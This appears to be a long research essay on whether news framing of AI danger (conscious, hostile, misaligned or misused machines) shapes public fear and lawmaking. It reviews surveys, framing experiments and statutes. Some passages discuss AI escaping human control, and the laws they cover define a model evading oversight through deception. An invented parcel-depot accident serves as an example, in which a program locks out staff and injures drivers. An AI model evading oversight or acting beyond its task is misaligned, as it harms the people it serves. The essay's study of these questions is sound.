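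Only about 17 people (5 per cent) thought AI incapable of harm. One doubted that AI was a big problem because "I don't think that AI can have consciousness". Another saw no reason for AI to take over because machines don't experience real emotion. People who reasoned this way had accepted the premise of the sentience and malice frames, that only a machine with feelings could be dangerous, and concluded that a machine without feelings must be safe. This supports the Future of Life Institute's complaint about "conscious and/or evil" robots, because it suggests that the frame may reassure readers as well as frighten them. The 5 per cent also included people who thought that AI was not intelligent or autonomous enough to do harm, so fewer than 17 may have reasoned this way.

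The roughly 30 people who relied on human control made a different mistake. One wrote, "It will only do as programed". But the trouble at the parcel depot arose because the program followed its engineers' instructions exactly. Another person asked why nobody could just switch off a dangerous AI, a question Russell had answered in 2014.

Rethink Priorities did not sort the comments of those who agreed with the statement, so it is unknown how many worried people shared these assumptions. Many of the comments merely repeated that AI was a risk. The researchers acknowledge that people may have made up their reasons after deciding how they felt. If so, correcting a mistake in those reasons might not change anybody's mind.

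### Are people who think AI is conscious more afraid?

A substantial minority of Americans believe that conscious AI already exists. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues put the figure at 18.8 per cent in 2023. The next AIMS survey, in November and December 2024, questioned 1,099 adults recruited by the polling company Ipsos and other panels to match the population. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 17 per cent of them believed that sentient robots or AIs existed, 45 per cent did not, and 38 per cent were unsure.

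Belief that AI is already sentient can't explain most of the public's fear that it will cause human extinction. Nearly half of Americans surveyed in 2023 thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but fewer than one in five thought it was already sentient. Even if all of those who thought it was sentient also expected extinction, roughly three in five of the people who expected extinction did not think AI was sentient yet. Some of them may have thought it would become sentient later. Respondents to the 2024 survey expected sentient AI soon if it was possible at all, but a quarter said it was impossible.

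It is harder to establish whether the believers were more frightened than everyone else, because the published comparison is between samples, not between believers and doubters. Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 Americans on Prolific, of whom only 11 per cent thought that sentient AI existed. The Prolific sample also felt less threatened by AI, scoring 4.47 on the survey's index of threat against 4.72 in the other sample. This is consistent with a link between belief in sentience and fear, but the Prolific sample was also more educated, more liberal and more used to AI, which could also explain the difference.

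Sentient AI seems to make people uneasy. Support for banning its development grew from 58 per cent in 2021 to 62 per cent in 2023 and 66 per cent in the 2024 sample that matched the population. But people might want a ban to protect humanity from conscious machines, or to spare conscious machines from suffering, as some campaigners for model welfare would. In the experiments reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025), describing an AI as able to act on its own raised people's sense of threat more than describing it as sentient did.

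### Do people get these beliefs from the news?

The survey evidence is weak and doesn't clearly show that people who read or watch the most about AI fear it the most. That pattern should appear if newspapers and films taught people to fear AI.

The AIMS survey asked in one question how often people read or watched anything about robots or AI, including stories, films, television, comics, news, product descriptions and journal articles. To find out why the Prolific sample felt less threatened, Pauketat and colleagues calculated how much of the gap each difference between the samples could explain. The Prolific participants had seen more about AI, and this accounted for 39 per cent of the gap in perceived threat. Since this was the less threatened group, people who saw more about AI must have tended to feel slightly less threatened. Direct experience, such as talking to a chatbot, worked in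 the opposite direction. The question covered everything from *Terminator* films to reports on cancer screening, so the answers don't show which kind of story matters.

Cave and colleagues also found that 47.1 per cent of people in higher-status occupational groups had heard that computers might become more powerful than people, against 38.7 per cent in lower-status groups. This fits poorly with blaming tabloids. The difference surprised the researchers, who believed that tabloids often illustrated even harmless AI stories with the robot from *Terminator*. Perhaps readers skipped those stories, or remembered the robot without connecting it to a claim about power. When asked to describe AI to a friend, 25 per cent of respondents mentioned robots, but only 14 of 622 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*.

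Even a strong link between reading AI news and fearing AI would not show that the news caused the fear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people are anxious about technology in general and 100 are calm, and that the anxious people read more about AI because they want information. If 60 per cent of the anxious and 20 per cent of the calm fear AI whether or not they read about it, fear will still be more common among people who read more, because a larger share of them are anxious.

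| | Read AI news | Don't read AI news |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious people who fear AI | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Calm people who fear AI | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| Everyone who fears AI | 52 of 100 | 28 of 100 |

Within each group, readers and non-readers are equally afraid of AI. A researcher who saw only the bottom row, where readers are almost twice as likely to fear AI, might conclude that the coverage had frightened readers.

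Researchers usually try to deal with this by comparing people who are alike in traits such as age, education and politics, but they can only do so for traits they have measured. In the AIMS comparison, the measured differences together implied that the Prolific sample should have felt more threatened than the other sample, but it felt less threatened. Some unmeasured difference must have outweighed the measured ones.

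Beliefs about AI can also influence whether people use it and what they read about it. In a March poll by the *Economist* and YouGov (2026), 62 per cent of Americans who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 47 per cent of all Americans. Using AI may have reassured people, or people who disliked it may have refused to try it. Similarly, people who already expect machines to take over may choose to read articles that support that view.

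Surveying the same people before and after a burst of coverage, such as the one after Coxon's resignation, would show whether the coverage or the alarm came first, but it would not rule out a third cause of both. For example, if an AI model really broke into a company's servers, that could alarm people and fill the newspapers at the same time. Researchers avoid this problem in experiments by randomly assigning which story each person reads.

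## Does the wording of a story change what readers believe?

Since at least 2018, researchers have run experiments that randomly assign people to read different texts about AI. Random assignment puts roughly equal numbers of anxious and calm people in each group, so if the groups then answer differently, the cause is either the texts or chance. Most of these experiments compared hopeful texts with frightening ones, or human-like descriptions of AI with plain ones, and found small effects or none. Only one team came close to comparing texts about a conscious machine with texts about other kinds of dangerous machine.

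The experiments used different questionnaires, so their results are easiest to compare using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual answers vary). At *d* = 0.2, a person picked at random from the group with the higher average has about a 56 per cent chance of scoring higher than a person picked at random from the other group. The chance is 64 per cent at *d* = 0.5 and 50 per cent at *d* = 0, where the averages are equal.

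### Progress or Pandora's box

After the count of 64 articles and news segments, Obozintsev ran an experiment on the two most common frames. Forty-three of the 64 presented AI as social progress (67 per cent, though the thesis prints 57), and 21 used the Pandora's box frame. Obozintsev made four versions of a *New York Times* column about software that recognises people's emotions. They covered the benefits, the dangers, both or neither. In March 2018, 176 students at an American university each read one version for extra credit, then answered questions about their feelings, AI's safety and its likely effect on society.

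The version labelled Pandora's box warned that insurers might raise fees for customers who seemed depressed, and that employers might reprimand staff who looked bored. This is the misuse frame and has little to do with runaway technology, so the experiment could not have shown how readers respond to a machine that escapes control.

The four groups gave similar answers to almost every question. The one exception was that students who read about both benefits and dangers felt more hopeful and enthusiastic than students who read about only one. Obozintsev suggests that the students already associated AI with danger, so including the dangers made the article's account of the benefits more believable. The first half of that explanation is supported by what the students wrote. Most of those who described what AI brought to mind mentioned a threat to humanity, whichever version they had read, with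 answers such as "Robot apocalypse" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies".

The exception may still be due to chance. Obozintsev ran more than thirty statistical tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, so one or two were likely. The many null results are also weak evidence of no effect, because each test compared two groups of about 88 students, and groups of that size would reveal an effect of *d* = 0.17 only about one time in five. The questionnaire also did not check whether the students had read the article.

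Paul Brewer, who supervised the thesis, then helped run a much larger experiment. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults from a nationally representative panel in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some also read a sentence on how AI could improve lives, some read one on how it "could spell the end of humanity", some read both, and the rest read neither. Participants then said how much they supported developing, funding and banning AI, and the researchers combined their answers into a score from 0 (opposed to AI) to 4 (in favour).

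The average score was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. The only reliable difference was between the hopeful and the frightening sentence, so neither had a reliable effect compared with no sentence. The researchers report the difference between the two as *d* = 0.17, but their printed averages imply a value nearer 0.2.

Bingaman and colleagues also varied the pictures. People saw either an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri, two friendly-looking robots, the Skynet logo with a Terminator and Ultron (a villainous AI from the *Avengers* films), or no picture. The pictures had no reliable effect on their own but a small one in combination with the sentences. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the hopeful sentence beside the smart speaker and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the frightening sentence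 beside Skynet. That gap of about half a point is probably exaggerated, because it compares the highest and lowest of sixteen groups of about 120 people each.

The frightening sentence gives no cause for the end of humanity, but a picture of Skynet suggests one. Bingaman and colleagues don't report a test of whether people who read the sentence beside Skynet were more opposed to AI than people who read it with no picture. Such a difference would have been some evidence that a hostile machine frightens people more than an unexplained danger.

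The experiment included a group that read both sentences because the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman had argued in 2007 that opposing frames of similar strength can cancel each other out, and that people with firm opinions are harder to move with any frame. That group scored between the other two, which is consistent with cancellation, but it didn't differ reliably from either, so the experiment is largely inconclusive. The argument matters more outside the laboratory, where one article can contain several frames. The *Daily Mail* article on whether AI could destroy humanity gave all four explanations of the danger on one page.

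### Real articles and videos

In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks, questioned 500 Americans and Dutch people before and after they read a real news article or watched a real news video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

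A survey in April 2023 repeated the exercise with 350 Americans, fifty for each of seven items. Participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, estimated the probability that AI would do so, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

| Item | People who ranked AI higher afterwards | Rise in estimated probability | Rise in concern |
|---|---|---|---|
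| *The Economist* | 52% | About 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| *Time*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| *Time*, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | 30–48% | About 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | About 30% | About 8 points | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | About 30% | About 4 points | 0.9 |

These shifts are much larger than those a single sentence produced, but the design inflates them. There was no comparison group. Someone who has just read about AI and extinction will easily think of AI when asked to list causes of extinction, and can guess which answer the researchers hope for. People who read an article about asteroids would probably have moved asteroids up their lists. A group that read something unrelated would have shown how much of the change came from answering the same questions twice.

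The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade more, since more than 80 per cent of participants trusted *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with about 58 per cent for Fox News. But with fifty people per item, the gap between 48 and 30 per cent is not quite statistically significant. Yudkowsky's article, which uses the misalignment frame, produced the largest rise in estimated probability. However, the items also differed in author, length, outlet and tone, so this result doesn't establish that the frame caused the rise.

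Some of the change in readers' beliefs may also have come from seeing only one side of the argument. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed about 570 people on arguments about AI risk. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* reports that people who also read counterarguments lowered their estimate of existential risk more often than they raised it. A language model wrote this summary, so it should be read with some caution. Without counterarguments, the average estimate rose by only 1.3 per cent, according to the summary. Whether people typed their answer, moved a slider or pressed a button also affected the estimates and how much they changed.

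### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics such as Philip Ball fear that stories about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in all. One group saw five headlines with their opening lines about AI's existential risks, a second saw five about its immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

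The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines, in points on the scale shown. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correction for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three experiments.

| What participants rated | February 2024, 3,000 Americans | May 2024, 3,000 Americans and Britons | June 2024, 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
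| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | Not compared | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | Not compared | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happened (1–10) | Not compared | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not compared | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Extinction stories did not clearly distract people from immediate harms. Distraction would make the figures in the last three rows negative, but only one is, a fall of 0.42 in May that narrowly missed the corrected significance threshold and did not recur in the larger June experiment. People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and thought AI more capable of causing them. In February, the extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of immediate harm, which fits Clearer Thinking's survey finding that people who worry about one AI risk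 tend to worry about the others.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on person-like descriptions of AI, notes that the result answers the distraction argument only for individual readers. It leaves open whether extinction stories change what institutions fund and regulate. Readers can become more worried about several risks at once, but newspapers have limited space, so coverage of one risk can displace coverage of another.

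Hoes and Gilardi also sorted headlines by the size and timing of the harm, not by its cause. Their immediate harms include both biased decisions, which may be unintended, and fake pornography, which people make on purpose. The extinction headlines raised the perceived danger, but the experiment can't show whether headlines about a hostile machine would have raised it more than headlines about an indifferent one.

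The same is true of *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which found that messages about jobs and children mobilised people better than messages about extinction. It attributes the weakness of extinction messages to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and the story's lack of personal relevance. All three reasons would apply to extinction by any cause. The two papers' results are compatible, since a headline can make a danger seem more real without making anyone want to act on it.

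### Does "thinks" make a difference?

Another group of experiments varied the wording and kept the facts the same. Critics of person-like language worry that it makes people trust AI too much. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people eight pairs of invented products, such as two health apps or two drones. They described one product in each pair, chosen at random, in person-like language and the other without it. Participants chose the product they would trust more, either for themselves or for users in general.

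When people chose for themselves, they picked the product with the person-like description 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51 per cent. Chance could easily move that figure by about a point and a half either way, so on average the wording changed at most a few choices in every hundred. This null result is more informative than Obozintsev's because the sample was large enough to rule out a larger average effect.

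Participants preferred person-like descriptions of some products, including personal assistants and systems that recommend things to buy or invest in. In the first of two rounds, those descriptions used verbs of thought, such as "know" and "decide", which suggested that this kind of wording was persuasive. For the second round, Inie and colleagues swapped the kinds of wording between products. People still preferred the person-like descriptions of the assistants, which now used verbs of action, while verbs of thought gave no advantage to the products that now had them. The type of product seems to have mattered more than the type of wording. Many participants explained their choices by what could go wrong, and one wrote, "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people".

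These people were judging products they might be sold, not stories about danger. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used material closer to news coverage in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles, press releases and white papers about language models or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, which left 815 people, including 97 who read a "Doomsday" packet of unedited articles about catastrophic risks.

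Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which express how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under another. With this method, a large sample that shows no difference can be evidence that the wording has little effect, whereas an ordinary significance test would only fail to detect an effect. The evidence favoured no difference between person-like and plain wording for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other.

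Readers of the Doomsday packet did come to see AI's effect on society as more negative (Bayes factor about 147,000) and to have less faith in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). The evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style, but the comparison is uneven because the study compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. Some of the change may have come from answering a second survey, as with the Existential Risk Observatory's tests.

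If substance does matter more than wording, these null results don't show how readers would respond to the sentience frame, which changes both the wording and the cause of the harm.

### A machine that feels or a machine that acts

In four experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, 2,702 Americans read different descriptions of an invented assistant called Corion. In the autonomous version, Corion switched itself on when a cool breeze came in, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind instead. In the sentient version, it felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content for hours. In other versions, it was neither autonomous nor sentient, or it was both. Participants then rated how far they agreed that AI in general may be harmful, for example to future generations, and how far they supported bans on advanced AI.

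| Participants | What the researchers varied | Effect on perceived harm from AI | Effect on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 254 | Autonomy | *d* = 0.28 | None |
| 256 | Sentience | *d* = 0.32 | *d* = 0.30 |
| 741 | Both, under separate labels | Autonomy about 0.24; sentience none | Sentience slightly lowered it |
| 1,451 | Both, without labels | Autonomy about 0.11; sentience none | None |

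"None" means no statistically significant effect, and the two approximate values are conversions from the published test statistics. Sentience made people feel threatened only in the experiment in which the text said nothing about autonomy. Those readers assumed that the sentient Corion was more autonomous, rating it about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale than the one without feelings. When the text stated separately whether Corion could act on its own, sentience did not make readers feel more threatened.

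The most natural interpretation is that people feared a conscious machine because they assumed it would act independently, which would match the argument that consciousness alone doesn't explain danger. Pauketat and colleagues ran the larger experiments later, so they mention another possibility, that the change reflects different news coverage after ChatGPT appeared. Autonomy also had a smaller effect as the samples grew, and it never increased support for bans.

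The experiments don't compare the sentience frame with the misalignment frame. Corion harms nobody, and it is autonomous because it abandons its task, whereas the parcel-depot program did damage by sticking to its task. Corion does have a grievance, because its boss blames it for a mistake and makes it work overtime after its colleagues have stopped, but that passage is the same in every version. Readers in any group could have inferred malice from it, so the results can't show what malice would add.

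### What a single reading can show

Almost all of these researchers measured opinions within minutes of a single reading. Newspaper readers see dozens of stories about AI a year, and nobody knows whether the effects build up or fade. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each story shifts readers by a fiftieth of a standard deviation, too little for any of these experiments to detect. Fifty stories would then move readers by a full standard deviation, a very large change, if the shifts lasted, but would have no lasting effect if each shift faded within a day.

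Apart from Obozintsev's students and Bingaman and colleagues' panel, the participants came mainly from Prolific, whose users are more used to AI than most Americans. Random assignment still makes the comparisons between groups fair, but the effects would be larger in the general population if people who know little about AI are easier to persuade. One other experiment tested frames on American state legislators instead of the public.

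Even the control groups had heard of dangerous AI before they took part. In December 2022, about 7 per cent of the Existential Risk Observatory's participants named AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction before they were given anything to read about it, and by April 2023 it was 12 per cent. In a later update, which counted "robots" and "computers" as AI but not "technology", the figure for Americans was 34 per cent. An experiment in 2026 therefore measures what one more story adds to many earlier ones, and a small effect may mean only that the earlier stories had already changed readers' beliefs. Chong and Druckman's point about firm opinions applies here too, because a new frame has less effect on people who have made up their minds about AI.

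Hardly any of the researchers tested competing explanations against each other. Those who did, such as Bingaman and colleagues, set good news against bad news, whereas the coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic offered competing accounts of what was dangerous.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have changed only the reason a machine is dangerous in a story. To test whether that reason affects what readers believe, a researcher would have to keep the event, harm, length and outlet the same. Participants would read about a conscious machine, a hostile one, one with a badly chosen goal, or people using a machine to do harm. Existing experiments changed the tone, the topic, the size of the harm, the verbs or the machine's abilities.

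An experiment could start with the four versions of the parcel-depot accident. A fifth version would report the locked-out dispatchers and the injured drivers, and say that investigators did not yet know the cause. It would be a better control than no story, because every group would read about the same injuries. The researcher should add one or two other incidents, perhaps one involving a hospital program that sets doses, so that the results don't depend on what people think of delivery vans.

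Afterwards, participants would explain in their own words why the accident happened, to show whether they had taken in the cause. They would then rate how dangerous they thought AI was and how much they supported each frame's remedy, such as banning machines that could become conscious or punishing the people in charge. The remedy questions matter most, because the versions might frighten people equally and still lead them to want different laws. Half of the participants would also read a rebuttal in which an engineer blamed a different cause, and everyone would answer the questions again two weeks later.

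The sample would have to be large. To detect an effect of size *d* between two groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²,

where *z*₁ depends on how strictly the researcher guards against false alarms and *z*₂ on how likely the experiment should be to find a real effect. Four explanations make six pairs to compare, so each pair needs a stricter threshold than the usual 5 per cent, which puts *z*₁ at about 2.64. For an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect, *z*₂ is 0.84. If *d* is 0.17, the difference between hope and doom that Bingaman and colleagues reported, each version needs about 840 readers and the five versions need 4,200. That is fewer than the 4,800 people in the largest experiment by Hoes and Gilardi. If the effect is as small as the 0.11 that Pauketat and colleagues found for autonomy in their largest sample, the total rises to about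 10,000, before any increase for the rebuttal or for people who drop out.

In the Corion experiments, the conscious program and the one with the bad goal both lock out the dispatchers on their own initiative. This suggests that the two versions might frighten people about equally, if people are frightened by a program acting independently.

An average could also hide opposite reactions to the story about a conscious program. A few people told Rethink Priorities that AI can't be dangerous without consciousness or emotions. Readers who think this might dismiss the story and feel safer, while readers who believe that conscious programs already exist might feel more afraid. If half of the readers moved up by 0.3 and the other half down by 0.3, the average would not change, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the story had no effect. To avoid this, the researcher would need to ask participants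 what they believe about conscious machines some days before they read the story, so that the question itself doesn't suggest the idea to them.

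## Have these explanations influenced lawmakers?

The best evidence comes from the only experiment that tested stories about AI on lawmakers. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff partnered with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices in late 2021, choosing at random which email each office received.

The researchers used six emails, each containing a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or only background on the think tank. Each of these three types had a version about technological competition and a version about ethics. All six invited the legislator to a webinar that December. The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked a link, registered or attended.

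Offices that received expert information engaged 28 per cent more than those that received only the background, and offices that received a story engaged 34 per cent more. These are relative increases, so if, for example, 10 in 100 offices had responded to the background email, about 13 in 100 would have responded to either of the others. Schiff and Schiff treat stories and expert information as equally effective. The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones, and offices in states with little experience of AI policy engaged more.

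A good story therefore attracts a legislator's attention about as well as a fact sheet. The story format may not be the reason, since the background email contained little beyond a link to the think tank's website. Any email with some substance might have attracted as much attention.

The stories also had little to do with dangerous machines. Schiff and Schiff (2024) describe one about growing competition between the United States and China, and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition match. The police did not mean to arrest the wrong man, so even the second story is closer to carelessness than to misuse.

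A click also doesn't show that anybody changed their mind. Experiments on other topics suggest that a message can get attention without winning agreement. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials with emails about substance use. However, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies.

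### What officials say when asked

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected officials from American counties, cities and townships before and after the launch of ChatGPT, 524 in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent, with the largest increase among Republicans, from 43 to 68 per cent. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent.

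Popular news sites published many more warnings about AI in the same period, so the press may have alarmed these officials. But the officials could also have tried ChatGPT themselves, heard from worried constituents or followed their parties. Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences. The officials most often expected more surveillance (83 per cent) and more misinformation (69 per cent), both mostly about what people do with AI. None of the main findings concerns conscious machines or loss of control.

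A similar survey of British MPs was just too early to reflect coverage of the extinction statement, which came out on 30 May 2023. YouGov questioned 108 MPs between 3 and 31 May for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). Forty-four per cent were optimistic about AI, and 23 per cent felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. The questions covered jobs, fairness, the speed of change and uses such as financial scoring.

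The researchers who ran the email experiment then surveyed legislative offices. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports the results together with four case studies. Only 129 offices replied, about 2 per cent of those invited. Of these, 65 per cent wanted to start regulating AI at once, and 73 per cent considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. The full questionnaire has no item on extinction, consciousness or loss of control. Its question on driverless cars mentions the worry that they are "vulnerable to malfunctioning or being hacked", which combines an accident and a crime in one answer.

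The case studies give the clearest sign that the explanation of a harm can affect votes. In 2019 Idaho's legislature considered a bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software might be racially biased, and opponents denied this was a problem. The sponsor then argued that nobody could see how the software weighed its factors. Legislators dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and the bill passed unanimously. In Colorado two years later, a bill on insurance pricing centred on racial discrimination and passed on a party-line vote. The contents of the Idaho bill changed along with the argument for it, so its unanimous passage can't be attributed to the new explanation alone.

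Jacobson and colleagues conclude that the two parties find it easier to agree on AI while the problem stays vague, and that "lack of specificity may be a strategy". Warnings of extinction are often vague. The *Campaign Statement* from ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for limits on superintelligence, cites the risk of extinction and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems, but does not explain how such a system would do harm. More than 100 British parliamentarians from different parties support it.

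### Hearings and debates

No published study appears to have counted how often lawmakers attribute the danger of AI to consciousness, hostility, badly chosen goals or misuse. The closest work looks at discussion of AI in general. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses at six US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. She identified three recurring ideas: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it.

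Leach's three themes don't show that senators ignored extinction, because she was looking for beliefs that favour the industry and did not count how often each subject came up. Stuart Russell testified at one of the hearings, but she quotes his estimate that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, not his argument about goals.

When a warning doesn't give a cause, listeners can fill the gap with a danger that already worries them, as Senator Richard Blumenthal did at the first hearing, on 16 May 2023. Blumenthal, the chairman, read out an old remark by Sam Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have had in mind the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own worst fear.

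British parliamentarians have been more specific. In a Commons debate on 10 December 2025, Iqbal Mohamed MP listed "autonomous weapons, cyber-attacks, biological threats or escaping human control" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Most of these are forms of misuse, but the last is an outcome that could have any cause. A month later, Lord Fairfax of Cameron told the House of Lords that superintelligence was the most pressing issue facing humanity. He quoted the extinction statement and a warning from Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Neither man described a conscious or hostile machine in these passages.

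Mohamed also thanked two members of the campaign group PauseAI and urged every MP to read its briefing, and Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. This is unusually direct evidence of influence, but by campaigners rather than newspapers.

Researchers could use existing tools to count explanations in such speeches. *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025) describes a method in which a language model reads parliamentary speeches on AI and marks sentences that contain a frame in Entman's sense. Researchers would still have to add separate codes for the four causes. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of narratives in AI policy, compares three ways of imagining AI's future, using one text from each of three groups of activists and thinkers, none of them legislators.

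### Four episodes from 2018 and 2023

Senior politicians have referred to alarming stories about AI a few times on the public record. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI reported that press coverage was extensive and important but could occasionally be sensationalist. It advised the government not to intervene in how journalists reported on AI, and to build public trust by explaining the risks. These peers knew about the killer-robot headlines and discounted them, which is a different kind of influence from the one critics of the press fear.

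Five years later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded directly to the news. After the extinction statement, he said that people would be concerned by reports that AI posed existential risks and that he wanted to reassure them. The reports probably had not introduced him to the idea, because six days before the statement he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office's summary of the meeting already mentioned "existential threats".

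On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the extinction statement aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) lists her lectern, the White House and 10 Downing Street among the surprising places where existential risk had come up. She attributed the warning to AI developers, academics and experts. As *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) points out, the statement doesn't explicitly mention loss of control, so quoting it didn't commit her to any particular account of the danger. The Commission had proposed its AI law in 2021, two years before the statement.

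On 30 October 2023, the day President Biden signed an executive order on AI, the Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is an AI that has become sentient and turned on its makers. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, said if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Reed also said Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and heard cloned voices, both examples of misuse.

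This is the only one of these episodes in which a story about a conscious machine, in this case a fictional film, reached a head of government. The remark implies that Biden was already worried before he saw it, and the White House had invited AI executives to discuss the risks in May, two months before the film opened. The order he signed doesn't describe a sentient villain.

### How laws describe the danger

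Legal definitions show what governments decided to guard against more reliably than anecdotes do, because officials have to choose the words carefully. The table compares the danger described in four texts.

| Text | Misuse | Loss of control | Misaligned goals | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 (since revoked) | Help with weapons of mass destruction; cyber-attacks | A model evades human control or oversight through deception | Not in the definition | Not mentioned |
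| California's SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | Weapons of mass destruction; cyber-attacks | A model does grave harm with limited human oversight | Not in the definition | Not mentioned |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Expert-level help with such weapons | A model evades the control of its developer or user | Not in the definition | Not mentioned |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Weapons; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Listed as a source of loss of control | Not mentioned |

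All four cover misuse and some form of loss of control, and none of them depends on a machine becoming conscious. Only the European code lists misalignment with human intent or values as a possible source of loss of control. The other sources it lists include deception and power-seeking.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes SB 1047 as aimed largely at existential risk. That may accurately describe some supporters' motives, since one sponsor was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. But the bill set its threshold far below extinction, at mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

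Many crimes require intent, which a court could hardly establish for a program. The two Californian texts therefore classify an act by what it would be if a human had committed it. SB 53 applies this test to murder, assault, extortion and theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. The definition applies equally to a conscious model, a spiteful one and one with a badly chosen goal.

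The same merging of causes makes the counts of newspaper articles unreliable, but it makes sense here because a regulator needs to act before anyone knows why a model did something. The cause matters again for preventing the next accident. If the parcel company's scheduling program ran on one of the very large models that SB 53 covers, the model's developer would probably have to report the incident to the state, because a loss of control that causes bodily injury counts as a critical safety incident. The two injured drivers would still fall far short of the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage.

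A few American bills mention AI sentience in order to rule it out. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from becoming legal persons.

Some of the legal wording on misalignment came from a diplomatic text rather than from news coverage. At the summit that Sunak convened at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI's risks, which distinguished intentional misuse from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The EU's AI Act, adopted the following year, repeats that phrase in its preamble and credits "international approaches".

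### After the September 2026 warnings

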